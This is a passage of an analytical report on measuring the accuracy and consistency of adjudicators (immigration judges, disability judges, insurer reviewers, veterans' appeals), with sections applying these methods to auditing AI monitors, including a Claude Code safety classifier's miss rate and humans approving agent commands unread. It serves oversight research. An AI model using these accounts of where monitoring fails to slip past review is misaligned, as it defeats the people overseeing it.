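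The same problem affects comparisons between immigration courts. In TRAC's 2024 figures, the San Francisco court had a range of 90 points, but it had 50 judges. El Paso and Tucson are easier to compare because each had five judges. The range was 66 points in El Paso and 16 in Tucson.

National figures also mix offices with different claimants, so judges in the same office provide a better comparison. In Shreveport, one judge approved 84.5% of 412 claims and another approved 58.7% of 491. If the two judges had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap that large in far fewer than one in a million comparisons.

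Even this comparison is less clean than GAO's. The Social Security Administration's *ALJ Disposition Data FY 2025* lists each judge's awards and denials but does not separate cases assigned by rotation from the exceptions. The agency also cautions that these raw data do not account for judges' other duties. Inconsistent names can also cause errors. Chronicle Legal has two entries in one office that appear to be the same judge, one with a full first name and one with an initial.

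### The fall in asylum grants

Asylum decisions in 2026 show that grant rates can change a lot for reasons other than judges' skill. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), immigration judges denied 94.1% of claims in June 2026, granted 5.5%, and gave the remaining 0.4% of applicants another form of relief. The grant rate had been above 50% earlier in Joe Biden's presidency and had fallen to 32% by its end.

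New judges may explain part of the fall. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal year 2026, only 322 were serving before President Trump took office. But TRAC also followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, and three quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. The median increase was 28 percentage points and the mean was 33. These figures apparently count only the judges whose denial rates rose.

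If the law and the cases had stayed the same, a judge whose denial rate rose by 28 points between 2021 and 2026 would have decided at least 28% of cases differently in 2026, by Fischman's lower limit. Some of the judge's decisions in 2021 or 2026 would then have been wrong, unless the law allowed either outcome in all those cases.

However, the law changed, and the cases probably did too. The Board's new precedents bind immigration judges, and TRAC lists current policies, detention and the types of cases on a judge's docket among the influences on denial rates. Judges may also have felt pressure to deny more claims, since 279 of their colleagues resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The 130 who remained may not be typical, because judges who adapted to the new policies may have been more likely to stay. TRAC's figures don't show how much each of these influences mattered.

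### Less room to differ

When nearly every applicant loses, judges' grant rates have little room to differ. If the grant rates of a large group of judges average *m*, the average gap between two of them cannot exceed

2*m*(1 − *m*)

The gap reaches this limit only if every judge either grants every case or denies every case. The limit is 50 points when the average grant rate is 50%, and about 10 points when it is 5.5%.

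Ordinary differences between judges shrink too. The next table applies the standard deviation of 0.72 from GAO's Social Security model to courts with different typical grant rates.

| Typical judge | Strict judge (5th percentile) | Lenient judge (95th percentile) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 77% | 53 points |
| 20% | 7% | 45% | 38 points |
| 5.5% | 2% | 16% | 14 points |

The judges in the three rows differ equally in log-odds, but those in the last row look far more consistent. Real courts show the same pattern. In TRAC's figures for fiscal years 2012 to 2017, the five El Paso judges denied between 94.6% and 98.8% of claims, and the three in Lumpkin, Georgia, denied between 95.8% and 97.7%. In New York, where most applicants won, judges' denial rates ranged from 3.0% to 58.5%.

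Judges whose grant rates are similar and low may be making many errors or very few. If 30% of applicants deserve asylum and the judges together grant 5.5%, they must wrongly deny at least 24.5% of all applicants, however closely their rates match. The same judges could be right in almost every case if only 5% of applicants deserve asylum.

Ratios, unlike gaps, can exaggerate the differences between judges when grant rates are low. The most generous El Paso judge granted 5.4% of claims and the strictest 1.2%, so applicants were 4.5 times as likely to win with the most generous judge. But the strictest judge had granted only about two of 171 claims, and two more grants would have halved the ratio.

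### Whether to close the gaps

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues treat the gaps in grant rates as a failure of equal justice. They quote Robert Jackson, who as Attorney General in 1940 called it "obviously repugnant" that a judgment should depend largely on the personality of the judge. They recommend more training, stronger review on appeal and greater independence for the immigration courts, rather than quotas for grants.

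Legomsky's *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*, a response in the same volume of the *Stanford Law Review*, asks whether substantial consistency is possible without giving up too much. He concludes that people must sometimes "learn to live with unequal justice because the alternatives are worse" (quoted in Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, 2008). One of the things at stake is judges' independence, because a government that can make its judges decide alike can also make them decide the way it wants.

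Taylor describes the same tension throughout American government agencies. Agencies supervise the officials who decide cases partly to make their decisions accurate and consistent, but the agencies often have an interest in the outcome. Social Security judges have some protection because federal law exempts them from performance evaluations and generally requires good cause to discipline them. Immigration judges are Justice Department lawyers, and *With Fear, Favor, and Flawed Analysis* (2024) describes them as particularly susceptible to political pressure.

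Both sides want judges to be independent, so they disagree mainly about how much inconsistency to accept in return. It seems possible to reduce inconsistency somewhat without telling judges how to decide. In 2006 Attorney General Alberto Gonzales ordered a review of asylum disparities, and the immigration courts expanded training, mentoring and supervision. TRAC found that the disparities had fallen somewhat by 2009. They had risen again by 2016, after the backlog grew and managers began to focus on speed. Disparities among Social Security judges also narrowed without the agency dictating results, but neither episode shows that decisions became more accurate.

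The decline in grants since 2025 supports Legomsky's concern to the extent that it reflects pressure on judges. Such pressure would have made their decisions more uniform but reduced their independence, which Ramji-Nogales and colleagues wanted to strengthen.

Inconsistency is also harder to defend if it comes from poor work than if it comes from reasonable disagreement about the law. *With Fear, Favor, and Flawed Analysis* examined more than 500 written decisions by immigration judges and found patterns of incompetence and bias. Grant rates cannot reveal these faults, but the study does not establish how much the faults contribute to the gap between judges.

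A company does not owe a model overseer independence, so it can standardise its models' decisions more freely. It should be more careful with human reviewers, because a reviewer pressed to match the average approval rate can comply by approving or blocking a few more actions at random.

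## Timing records: what the speed and order of decisions reveal

Courts record the dates of their decisions, and software that asks a person to approve an AI agent's command can log the time of the response to a fraction of a second. An auditor can use such records to work out how long a case took from filing to decision, how much time the overseer spent on it, and where it fell in the day or in a run of cases. Each measure also depends on things other than the overseer's care.

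| Measure | What it might indicate | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from filing to decision | Delay or haste | Backlogs, postponements, changes of judge |
| Time spent on the case | How closely the overseer looked | Length of the file, difficulty, interruptions, help from staff |
| Place in the day or sequence | Fatigue, or the influence of earlier decisions | How staff schedule the cases |

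Time from filing to decision is the least informative timing measure for an individual judge, because most of it is time in the queue and the case may also move between judges. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* reports that different judges presided over the first and last proceeding in 28.7% of asylum cases. The total time can still affect the outcome, since Hausman found that people whose cases end quickly have less time to find a lawyer.

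### Judges who decide many cases

The number of cases a judge completes in a year roughly limits the average time the judge could have spent on each. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Oversight of ALJ Workload Trends* found that Social Security judges each completed between 1 and 3,620 cases in fiscal year 2010, including dismissals. A judge who completed 3,620 cases in a 2,000-hour working year would have had an average of 33 minutes for each, including any hearing. Many of the judges with low counts were new or had other duties.

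The same number of decisions can also require very different amounts of work in different years. According to GAO, the average case file grew from 166 pages in 2008 to 940 in 2020. A judge deciding 500 cases a year would have had 83,000 pages to read in 2008 and 470,000 in 2020. Reading all 470,000 in 2,000 hours would require almost four pages a minute and leave no time for hearings. Few judges at that pace can be reading everything, although some pages are duplicates and judges have found quicker ways through large files.

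In GAO's survey of 54 judges in six hearing offices, 81% said file size greatly affected whether they could reach the agency's expected output, and 72% said the same about the quality of the draft decisions staff write for them. A judge's case count can also mislead, because a dismissal adds one case to the total while an extra hearing to examine late evidence adds nothing.

Some evidence links high output with mistakes. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014) identified 44 judges who, in at least two years between 2007 and 2013, completed 700 or more cases and approved at least 85% of claims. In 2011, the agency had reviewed a random sample of approvals before paying them. It sent back 32% of the 44 judges' approvals, compared with 17% for all judges. About 27% of their returned cases ended in a denial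 or dismissal, compared with 23% for all judges. By that measure, about 9% of the 44 judges' approvals were wrong, compared with 4% for all judges.

The inspector general also took a new sample of 275 approvals by the 44 judges and estimated that 38 should have been denials or dismissals. The agency's reviewers would have reversed only five of these outright. The other 33 are an estimate of how many returned cases and missing files would have ended in a denial or dismissal. That estimate could be too low, because returned cases go back to the judge who approved them, and a lenient judge may well approve them again.

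These figures don't show that speed caused the mistakes, because the inspector general chose judges who were both fast and lenient. A lenient judge approves more doubtful claims at any speed. Leniency may also make judges faster, since, as the Mercatus Center explains, a judge must fully document a denial, which takes longer than writing an approval. The reviews also covered only approvals, so they don't measure how many wrong denials these judges avoided.

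A later report gives little support to the idea that lenient judges are generally faster. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) examined the 12 most generous and 12 strictest judges of fiscal year 2023, excluding those who completed 200 cases or fewer. The inspector general noticed that the strict judges usually decided fewer cases than others in their office, saw no such trend among the generous ones, and could not explain the difference. But averaging the published figures makes the difference disappear:

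| | Selected judges' average decisions | Average for other judges in their offices |
|---|---|---|
| 12 most generous | 231 | 267 |
| 12 strictest | 221 | 256 |

Both groups decided about 14% fewer cases than their colleagues. For most of the 24 judges, the Appeals Council also agreed with more than 70% of the decisions it reviewed, though for one judge it reviewed only two.

Social Security assigns most cases to its judges in rotation, so an easier docket probably doesn't explain why one judge is faster than another. It is a more likely explanation where overseers choose their own cases. A fair test of carelessness would take judges in one office who have similar approval rates but decide different numbers of cases, and re-check random samples of their approvals and denials. Speed and accuracy can also improve together. Lubbers and Ray report in *A Government Success Story* that giving Social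 Security judges feedback from data on their decisions improved both.

### The effect of the previous case

The order of cases can reveal errors that no single decision would. If two judges would decide the same application differently only because one has just granted asylum and the other has just denied it, the application's merits cannot explain the difference.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for this effect in 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 immigration judges. They compared each judge's decisions after a grant with those after a denial. Across all cases, a previous grant lowered the chance of a grant by 0.5 percentage points, which was only marginally significant based on the standard errors they presented in 2015. The effect was 1.1 points when they excluded judges who grant or deny nearly all applications of a given kind. It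 rose to 3.3 points when they also limited the comparison to consecutive cases on the same day whose applicants had entered the asylum system by the same route, either voluntarily or during deportation proceedings.

Judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant after two grants in a row than after two denials, a difference of about a fifth of the 29% average grant rate. Chen and colleagues estimate that 1.6% of decisions in the group with the 3.3-point effect would have been different if the previous case had not influenced the judge.

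It is unlikely that strong and weak applications happened to alternate, which would also explain the pattern. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges generally hear them in the order they arrive. A crisis abroad might bring a wave of strong claims, but that would make consecutive decisions more alike. Chen and colleagues also controlled for the judge's last five decisions, the last five by other judges in the court, the applicant's nationality, legal representation and the time of day. Measurable signs of a strong case did not alternate, though unmeasured ones could have.

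Their preferred explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar results is due to end. A judge who has just seen a genuine refugee may expect the next applicant to have a weaker claim. The results fit less well with judges keeping to a private quota of grants. Under a quota, only the number of recent grants should matter, but the latest decision had an effect even with that number held constant. The results could also come from a contrast effect, in which an ordinary claim looks weak after a strong one.

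The same study includes an experiment with bank loan officers in India, in which researchers randomised the order of the files and knew which loans had gone bad. When officers received flat pay, up to 9% of their decisions changed because of the previous one. The effect was smaller when pay depended on accuracy or when officers spent longer on a file. The officers chose how long to spend, so the link with time may only reflect more careful officers being slower.

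An auditor could not use this test to grade one judge. Suppose a judge decides *n* cases with grant rate *p*, and the previous decision has no effect. About *np* cases follow a grant and *n*(1 − *p*) follow a denial, so the difference between the two grant rates has a variance of

*p*(1 − *p*) / (*np*) + *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*(1 − *p*)) = 1/*n*

The standard error is 1/√*n*. The judges in the study averaged about 420 decisions each, which gives a standard error of almost 5 points, larger than the 3.3-point effect. The effect would reach twice its standard error only after about 3,700 decisions.

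A model overseer can easily decide many cases. If it examines each action in a fresh session, it has no memory of earlier actions, so they cannot affect its decision. If its earlier decisions remain in the text it reads, an auditor can replay the same actions in a different order and count how many decisions change.

### Meal breaks and parole

The most famous result about the timing of judges' decisions is much less secure. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards, according to *Judicial breakfast as an external factor in judicial decision making in courts*. The share of favourable rulings started each session at about 65%, fell almost to zero, and returned to about 65% after a meal break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then refuse parole because it is the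 easier option.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, replied that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who won parole much less often, usually came last within each prison's group. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation.

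Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average, and refusals about five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will therefore end the session with short cases, which are mostly refusals. In *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, Glöckner (2016) used simulations to show that this kind of planning could produce part of the decline in favourable rulings over a session, even without fatigue.

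In an exaggerated example, a session lasts 60 minutes, granting parole takes 15 minutes and refusing it takes 5. The judge can tell from each file how long the case will take and stops when the next one will not fit in the time left. The judge decides every case correctly, and 40% of prisoners deserve parole.

| Place in session | Share of heard cases that end in a grant |
|---|---|
| 1st | 40% |
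| 5th | 36% |
| 7th | 22% |
| 9th | 10% |
| 11th | 0% |

The judge can reach an eleventh case only if all eleven are refusals, because ten refusals and one grant would take 65 minutes. After the break, the rate returns to 40%. With the real difference of about two minutes, the decline would be gentler, so scheduling may not explain the whole pattern.

Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence because courts generally set the order of asylum cases without regard to their merits. An auditor who finds that approvals rise or fall during a shift should first find out who set the order of cases and when the shift ended.

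### 1.2 seconds per claim

Some decision times are so short that they show nobody reviewed the case. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on a system at Cigna, a large American health insurer, that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, from Becker's Payer Issues, quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "We literally click and submit." The doctor said 50 claims took ten seconds.

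The average also limits how many claims could have received a longer review. If a share *s* of claims took at least *t* seconds each, the average must be at least *s* × *t*. With an average of 1.2 seconds, *s* cannot exceed 1.2/*t*, so at most 4% of the claims took 30 seconds or more.

Volume alone can give a similar result. One Cigna doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in a month. Even if the doctor spent 160 working hours that month on nothing else, that leaves an average of less than ten seconds per claim.

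A short decision time proves that no review took place if it is shorter than some step the review requires, such as opening the file, and if the recorded time covers all of the work. A doctor who read 50 files in the morning and entered the decisions in one batch after lunch would also have very short recorded times. At Cigna, the former doctor's account and the company's internal documents rule out that explanation.

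The rejections may still have been correct. Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. A simple rule about which tests a plan covers could be right most of the time. But many states require a doctor to review the file, and in those states the review times are direct evidence that the company skipped a required step, however accurate its software is. Members who sued Cigna in California similarly complained that it had failed to conduct a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

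Long decision times prove much less than short ones. An overseer who takes 20 minutes may be reading closely, struggling with an easy case or taking a phone call. Hard cases also take longer, so an overseer's slowest decisions may include the most careful ones and still have the highest error rate.

### People who approve an agent's requests

An auditor can apply the Cigna test to the people who approve an agent's commands. At four words a second, a 40-word command takes about ten seconds to read. Someone who approves it after one second has probably not read it, though a developer who has approved the same test command 50 times can recognise it at a glance. The most revealing cases are therefore long commands that the person has never seen before, especially when they approve several different ones in a row, less than a second apart.

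The recorded decision time can be longer or shorter than the actual review. The clock starts when the request appears on the screen, even if no one is there. A user who has followed the agent's work may also know what it will ask, and so have done much of the review before the clock starts.

Approval times that shrink during a session may reflect fatigue, learning, or requests for routine steps in a plan the user has already approved. As with the parole boards, the order of requests is not random, because agents tend to read and plan first and make changes later. To account for this, an auditor can compare early and late requests of the same type, or shuffle the order when people review separate items from a queue.

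Breast screening in England provides such a test. Two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, usually in the same order, so any decline in attention would affect both on the same women. In a randomised trial covering nearly 1.2 million women, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second radiologist read some batches in the opposite order. This made no significant difference to how many cancers they found. If fatigue late in a batch were causing many misses, separating the two radiologists' tired periods should have helped. People reviewing agents' commands may still tire faster, since they have no second reader and often do the job alongside other work.

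### Faster asylum decisions in the UK

In 2024 the UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested what happens when AI shortens human review. It gave caseworkers one tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages, and another that searches its reports on conditions in applicants' home countries.

According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with the summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less time reviewing transcripts than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Both results rely on caseworkers' own reports, and the Home Office did not choose the participating offices to be representative.

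The evidence on quality is much weaker. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and found a similar share satisfactory, so the Home Office concluded that neither tool had affected quality. The evaluation does not give the sample size or the share found satisfactory in each group.

Even if reviewers had checked every case, the result would have been quite uncertain. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. If reviewers had found 85% satisfactory in both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have extended about 8 percentage points either side of zero, so the summaries could have made one decision in 15 worse without the trial detecting it. Checking only a sample makes the interval wider.

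Specialists in the trial also checked each summary before a caseworker saw it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The results therefore describe the tool combined with this review, and the 23 minutes don't include the specialists' time. Without that check, caseworkers would have to notice faulty summaries themselves, which would be harder because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from.

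*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critique by the campaign group Open Rights Group, argues that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English adds further risks of misinterpretation. EIN describes a legal opinion stressing that both tools "create new text" for the caseworker instead of just organising the sources. The caseworkers said in interviews that the summaries did not influence their decisions, but people are not always aware of what influences them.

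By November 2025 all asylum caseworkers had access to the search tool, and the department planned to introduce the summaries fully in the new year, as the minister Alex Norris told Parliament.

The 23 minutes saved could have come from less searching and rereading or from less attention to the evidence, and timing alone cannot show which. A company that shows people an AI-written summary of an agent's changes faces the same problem. It could compare decisions made with the summary to decisions made with the full record, using enough cases to detect a meaningful loss of quality.

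### How long a model takes

Response time is an even poorer guide to a model's effort. It consists roughly of

waiting time + time to process the input + output length / output speed

A model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it writes 500 tokens at 100 a second, the output takes five seconds. On a busy server that produces 25 a second, the same output takes 20 seconds, although the model has done the same work.

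A short response also doesn't prove that a model skipped the review, because a language model normally processes its entire input before it produces the first word of its answer. The fast first stage of the Claude Code classifier gives only a yes-or-no answer, yet it catches most dangerous actions. An auditor should look for other evidence of skipped reviews, such as files too long for the model to receive in full or requests the system approved automatically after a timeout.

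Output length is a better measure of a model's effort than response time because it doesn't depend on the hardware. The classifier provides some evidence that more reasoning helps, since its slower second stage seems to tell cases apart better as well as applying a higher threshold. But comparing the stages doesn't separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of reviewing the case a second time.

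More reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) constructed tasks on which models became less accurate the longer they reasoned, sometimes because irrelevant details distracted them. An overseer reading a long record of an agent's work could have the same problem.

A model may reason longer on harder cases, so its records could make long reasoning look harmful even if it helps. An auditor can avoid this problem by running the same cases under several reasoning limits and comparing both error rates across those limits.

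## Random re-review and repeated decisions of the same case

When an organisation picks decisions to re-check at random, claimants and their lawyers no longer influence which ones the second reviewer sees. Right and wrong decisions have the same chance of review, so the formula for the reversal rate reduces, as it did for death sentences, to

*R* = *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *s* is the chance that the reviewer overturns a wrong decision, and *f* is the chance that the reviewer overturns a right one. A random sample includes denials of people who never found a lawyer, which is why Hausman recommended random sampling for immigration appeals. It can also include approvals that nobody has a reason to contest.

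Reviewers still make mistakes when cases are re-reviewed at random. In the earlier example, 10% of Judge A's denials and 30% of Judge B's were wrong, but B had the lower reversal rate on appeal. If the same reviewer checked random samples of their denials, the reversal rates would be 11.5% for A and 14.0% for B. The order is correct, but a true gap of 20 percentage points looks like 2.5, because the reviewer still catches only half as large a share of the mistakes in B's thin files.

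An auditor who knows *s* and *f* can correct for this by calculating

*e* = (*R* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Auditors can estimate *s* and *f* by mixing cases with an established answer into the reviewer's work. The correction matters most when the overseer rarely errs. In the earlier table of agent actions, 34 of the 9,795 actions that the Claude Code classifier approved were dangerous, or 0.35%. A reviewer who caught 70% of those and wrongly objected to 1% of the harmless ones would object to 1.24% of all approvals, and about four in five objections would be mistaken.

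### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases in which the US Department of Veterans Affairs has refused a veteran benefits, mostly disability compensation. Veterans who lose there can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The Board had about 90 judges, who decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018. Each judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, and a typical case had thousands of pages of exhibits.

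In 1998 the Board set up a team of attorneys to read a random sample of draft decisions before they went out. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum suggesting a correction. The Board wanted the reviews to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back.

*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used the random selection to test whether the reviews worked. The study examined nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when the attorneys reviewed 5% to 10% of drafts. Because the drafts were chosen at random, any later difference between reviewed and unreviewed decisions would be an effect of the review.

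Ho and colleagues found no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. Their sample contained roughly 30,000 to 60,000 reviewed decisions, and they describe their estimates as precise, so they are unlikely to have missed a large effect.

Two of the researchers gave more detail in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Veterans were about as likely to appeal a decision that the attorneys had called "error-free" as one that nobody had reviewed. When veterans appealed such an "error-free" decision, the court reversed it or sent it back about three quarters of the time. The attorneys found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions.

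Attorneys who find errors in 6% of drafts can improve at most 6% of decisions, which explains much of the failure. If the court would otherwise send back 75% of appealed decisions, and every memorandum prevented a remand, the rate would fall only to about 69%. The researchers did not see even that small a drop, so the memoranda probably prevented few remands.

The reviews' two aims also conflicted, because every error the attorneys recorded lowered the accuracy rate the Board reported to Congress. That rate was between 91% and 95% for more than a decade. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the reviews were probably ineffective by design. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the Board used the reviews to reassure Congress. David Ames, a co-author of both articles, had run the review office. He describes the accuracy rate as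 "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*.

An AI company would face the same conflict if one team both corrected an overseer's mistakes and published the overseer's accuracy rate. The company could give the two jobs to separate teams. It could also copy the experiment by randomly leaving some low-risk decisions unreviewed and checking whether the reviewed ones turn out better.

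### What the Board counts as an error

The Board reported an accuracy rate of 94% for 2018, but that figure depends on what counts as an error. In fiscal year 2001 the Board reported a rate of 87%, but GAO (2002) calculated that it would have been 92% if the Board had ignored errors, such as a wrong format, that would not lead the court to return a case. GAO reported in 2005 that the Board had since stopped counting errors that could not cause a reversal or remand.

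The current rules, which Curda (2023) described to Congress for GAO in *VA Disability Benefits*, are also lenient. The attorneys look only for "undebatable" errors, out of respect for the judges' discretion. Most of the attorneys and their chief must agree on an error before they send the judge a memorandum, which the judge may ignore. At the time of the testimony, nobody at the Board checked whether judges made the corrections.

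The court, which applies a different standard, sent back all or part of more than 80% of the cases veterans appealed in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. About three quarters of the recorded reasons were that the Board had not adequately explained its findings.

These remand rates do not disprove the accuracy rate, because veterans choose which decisions to appeal. If they appealed 8% of decisions and the court sent back three quarters of those, the court would have found fault with 6% of all decisions, the same share as the Board's attorneys did in 2018. A better comparison is with the Board's workload in fiscal year 2022, when cases returned by the court made up almost 14% of the total and the Board's reported error rate in cases under its newer appeal rules was 8.1%. The court therefore seems to have found fault with a larger share of decisions than the Board's attorneys did, even though it saw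 only the ones that veterans appealed. The comparison is rough because the returned cases came from earlier decisions and from both the old and new appeal systems.

Board officials argue that the requirement to explain a decision adequately is subjective and gives the court wide discretion to send cases back. In many cases the lawyers for both sides agree to a remand before a judge examines the file, but court officials told GAO that these agreements generally acknowledge a mistake by the department or a need for more information. The court rarely reverses a decision outright, so its figures suggest that many decisions were poorly explained, but not that the same number of veterans should have won.

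The Board's sampling was adequate. Each month it reviewed about 137 cases under the old appeal rules and 164 under the new ones. If the true accuracy rate is about 90%, either monthly sample gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and a year of samples combined gives about 1.5 points. These margins cover only the difference between the sample result and what the attorneys would find if they read every draft. They don't account for errors that the attorneys miss or choose not to count.

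The Board also handled its accuracy data poorly. One official calculated the rates without anyone checking the work, and the Board lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined.

GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the agency's web page for the same audit, lists changes the Board has made since, none of which makes the definition of an error stricter. In December 2024 the Board adopted written procedures that require a second official to certify the accuracy rate calculation and staff to keep the data. It also renamed the rate the "quality assurance rate". Judges now have ten days to state whether they will correct an error, and officials report that most agree to do so. The Board also sends judges monthly reports on decisions the court returned.

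GAO recommended that the Board examine the causes of common errors and remands. The Board had hired a consultant to do this, but GAO still considered the recommendation unfinished in March 2025. The Board rejected another recommendation, to study whether its judges decide consistently. Officials said judges should be independent and remands do not necessarily reflect performance. GAO replied that it wanted the Board to use the results for training, not to force judges to agree.

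### Random checks of approvals at Social Security

Neither veterans nor disability claimants appeal decisions in their favour, but Social Security's Appeals Council can review approvals on its own initiative.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's decision in *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984) describes a large programme of such reviews, which the agency began in October 1981. Only 21% of the cases came from a national random sample. Another 63% came from individual judges, whom the agency at first chose for their high approval rates. The rest were approvals by new judges and cases that another office had referred.

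Mixing random and targeted cases gives a misleading error rate. In the 2011 review, the Council sent back 17% of the approvals sampled from all judges and 32% of the approvals sampled from the 44 fast and lenient judges. At those rates, a sample with three cases from such judges for every random one, as in 1981, would have a return rate of about 28%. An auditor can use the targeted cases to look for problems but should estimate the overall error rate from the random ones alone.

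The 1981 reviews followed a study that found the Council would change approvals more often when they came from judges with above-average approval rates. This differs from Hausman's finding that harsh immigration judges had ordinary reversal rates. One likely reason is that the Council can examine an approval without anyone having to find a lawyer first. The study's result suggests that lenient judges approve more doubtful claims, but it would also appear if the Council were stricter than most judges, because judges with lower thresholds would then disagree with it more often.

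The Council also returns a much larger share of approvals than the share that turn out to be wrong (about 4% in 2011). The other returned cases may have needed more evidence or a better explanation. An auditor should report both shares, because the first measures how well the file supports the decision and the second measures whether the result was right.

The reviews gave the agency an error rate and material for training. It built a tool that showed judges which of their decisions the Council had returned, with the reasons and related training material. But GAO found that the agency had reduced its emphasis on quality reviews and that the reviews might also be flawed, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

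Checking only approvals can also distort decisions. If reviewers look for a judge's wrong approvals but wrong denials are found only when someone appeals, the judge has a reason to deny doubtful claims. Reviewing random samples of both approvals and denials would remove that incentive and let the agency compare the two error rates. It can't compare them fairly now because courts see only the denials that claimants choose to appeal.

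### Two judges on the same refugee case

Random re-review compares an overseer with a reviewer whose standard may differ. When two overseers decide the same cases under similar rules, an auditor can also estimate how much of their disagreement comes from different thresholds and how much from inconsistent judgments about individual cases.

*Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) studies repeated decisions of the same case in Canada's Federal Court, which hears appeals from people the government has refused refugee status. A first judge reads the papers and decides whether the applicant has an arguable case. If so, a second judge holds a hearing. The court assigns judges to both rounds without looking at the merits. Between 1995 and 2012, first-round judges approved 14% of applications and second-round judges approved 44% of the applications that reached them, so about 6% succeeded overall.

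In Norris's model, each case has a strength *r*, and a judge approves it if

*r* > *γ* + *u*

Here *γ* is the judge's threshold, and *u* is an error that varies from case to case, with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. A judge with a high *γ* is strict, while one with a high *σ* is inconsistent, refusing some strong cases and approving some weak ones.

Approval rates alone cannot separate a judge's strictness from their consistency. If two judges approve the same share of cases, the more consistent judge's approvals should succeed more often in the second round. In the Canadian data, 37% of approvals by a judge at the 10th percentile succeeded in the second round, compared with 56% at the 90th. The differences changed little when Norris adjusted for the strictness of the judges in both rounds.

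Norris estimated that the typical first-round judge's errors had a standard deviation of 1.08, slightly larger than the standard deviation of case strength. The table shows the disagreement this implies between two first-round judges with the same approval rate. For comparison, the last row shows two judges who each approve 14% of cases at random.

| | Cases they decide differently | Approvals that the other judge would refuse |
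|---|---|---|
| Norris's main estimate | 13.2% | 57.6% |
| Norris's lower limit | 3.6% | 15.2% |
| Random approvals | 24.1% | 86.0% |

If two judges each approve 14% of cases, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 28% of cases under Fischman's limits. Second decisions on the same cases narrow this range considerably, but the main estimate assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If the same misleading file leads both judges into error, they will agree more often than that assumption implies.

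The average disagreement across all pairs of judges was 23.1%, compared with 13.2% for pairs with the same approval rate. Making every judge approve the same share of cases would therefore remove less than half of the disagreement, but an agency that relied on approval rates might then conclude that its judges had become consistent.

Norris also tested whether the remaining disagreement came from different views of the law. If it did, some pairs of judges with similar views should agree unusually often. Norris found no such pairs, which suggests that the disagreement came from mistakes in reading individual cases. The test would miss views that no two judges shared, though Norris considers these unlikely because the cases are fairly simple.

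Judges with more experience were much more consistent. In a court where every judge had less than a year's experience, the model implies that a judge would refuse 74% of the cases that an equally strict colleague approved. The figure falls to 54% after one year, 45% after five and 30% after ten. A heavier workload made judges with less than five years' experience less consistent but had no visible effect on more experienced judges, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

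The model also implies that 19.4% of applicants would have succeeded if all of them had received a hearing, compared with the 6% who did succeed. This is hard to check because second-round judges never see the cases that first-round judges refuse. One unusually lenient judge's record provides a partial check. After adjustments for where and when the cases arose, that judge approved 66.7% of applications, and 27.4% of those succeeded in the second round. At least 18.3% of that judge's applicants therefore had a case that would succeed at a hearing. But judges might decide cases differently if the court had to hold seven times as many hearings.

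The second judge can also be wrong, and may learn something at the hearing that the first could not have known. Norris also surveyed refugee lawyers, whose ratings of the judges' consistency matched the model's estimates only loosely. A judge rated one standard deviation more consistent had a *σ* about a tenth of a standard deviation lower.

An AI company can make the same comparison between two fast classifiers that send suspicious actions to a slower one. If both flag 5% of the same mix of actions, and the slower classifier confirms 40% of the first's flags and 20% of the second's, the first is probably better at identifying dangerous actions. The company can also send the slower classifier a random sample of the actions that neither flagged, which the Canadian court could not do.

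### AI-drafted questions for benefit examiners

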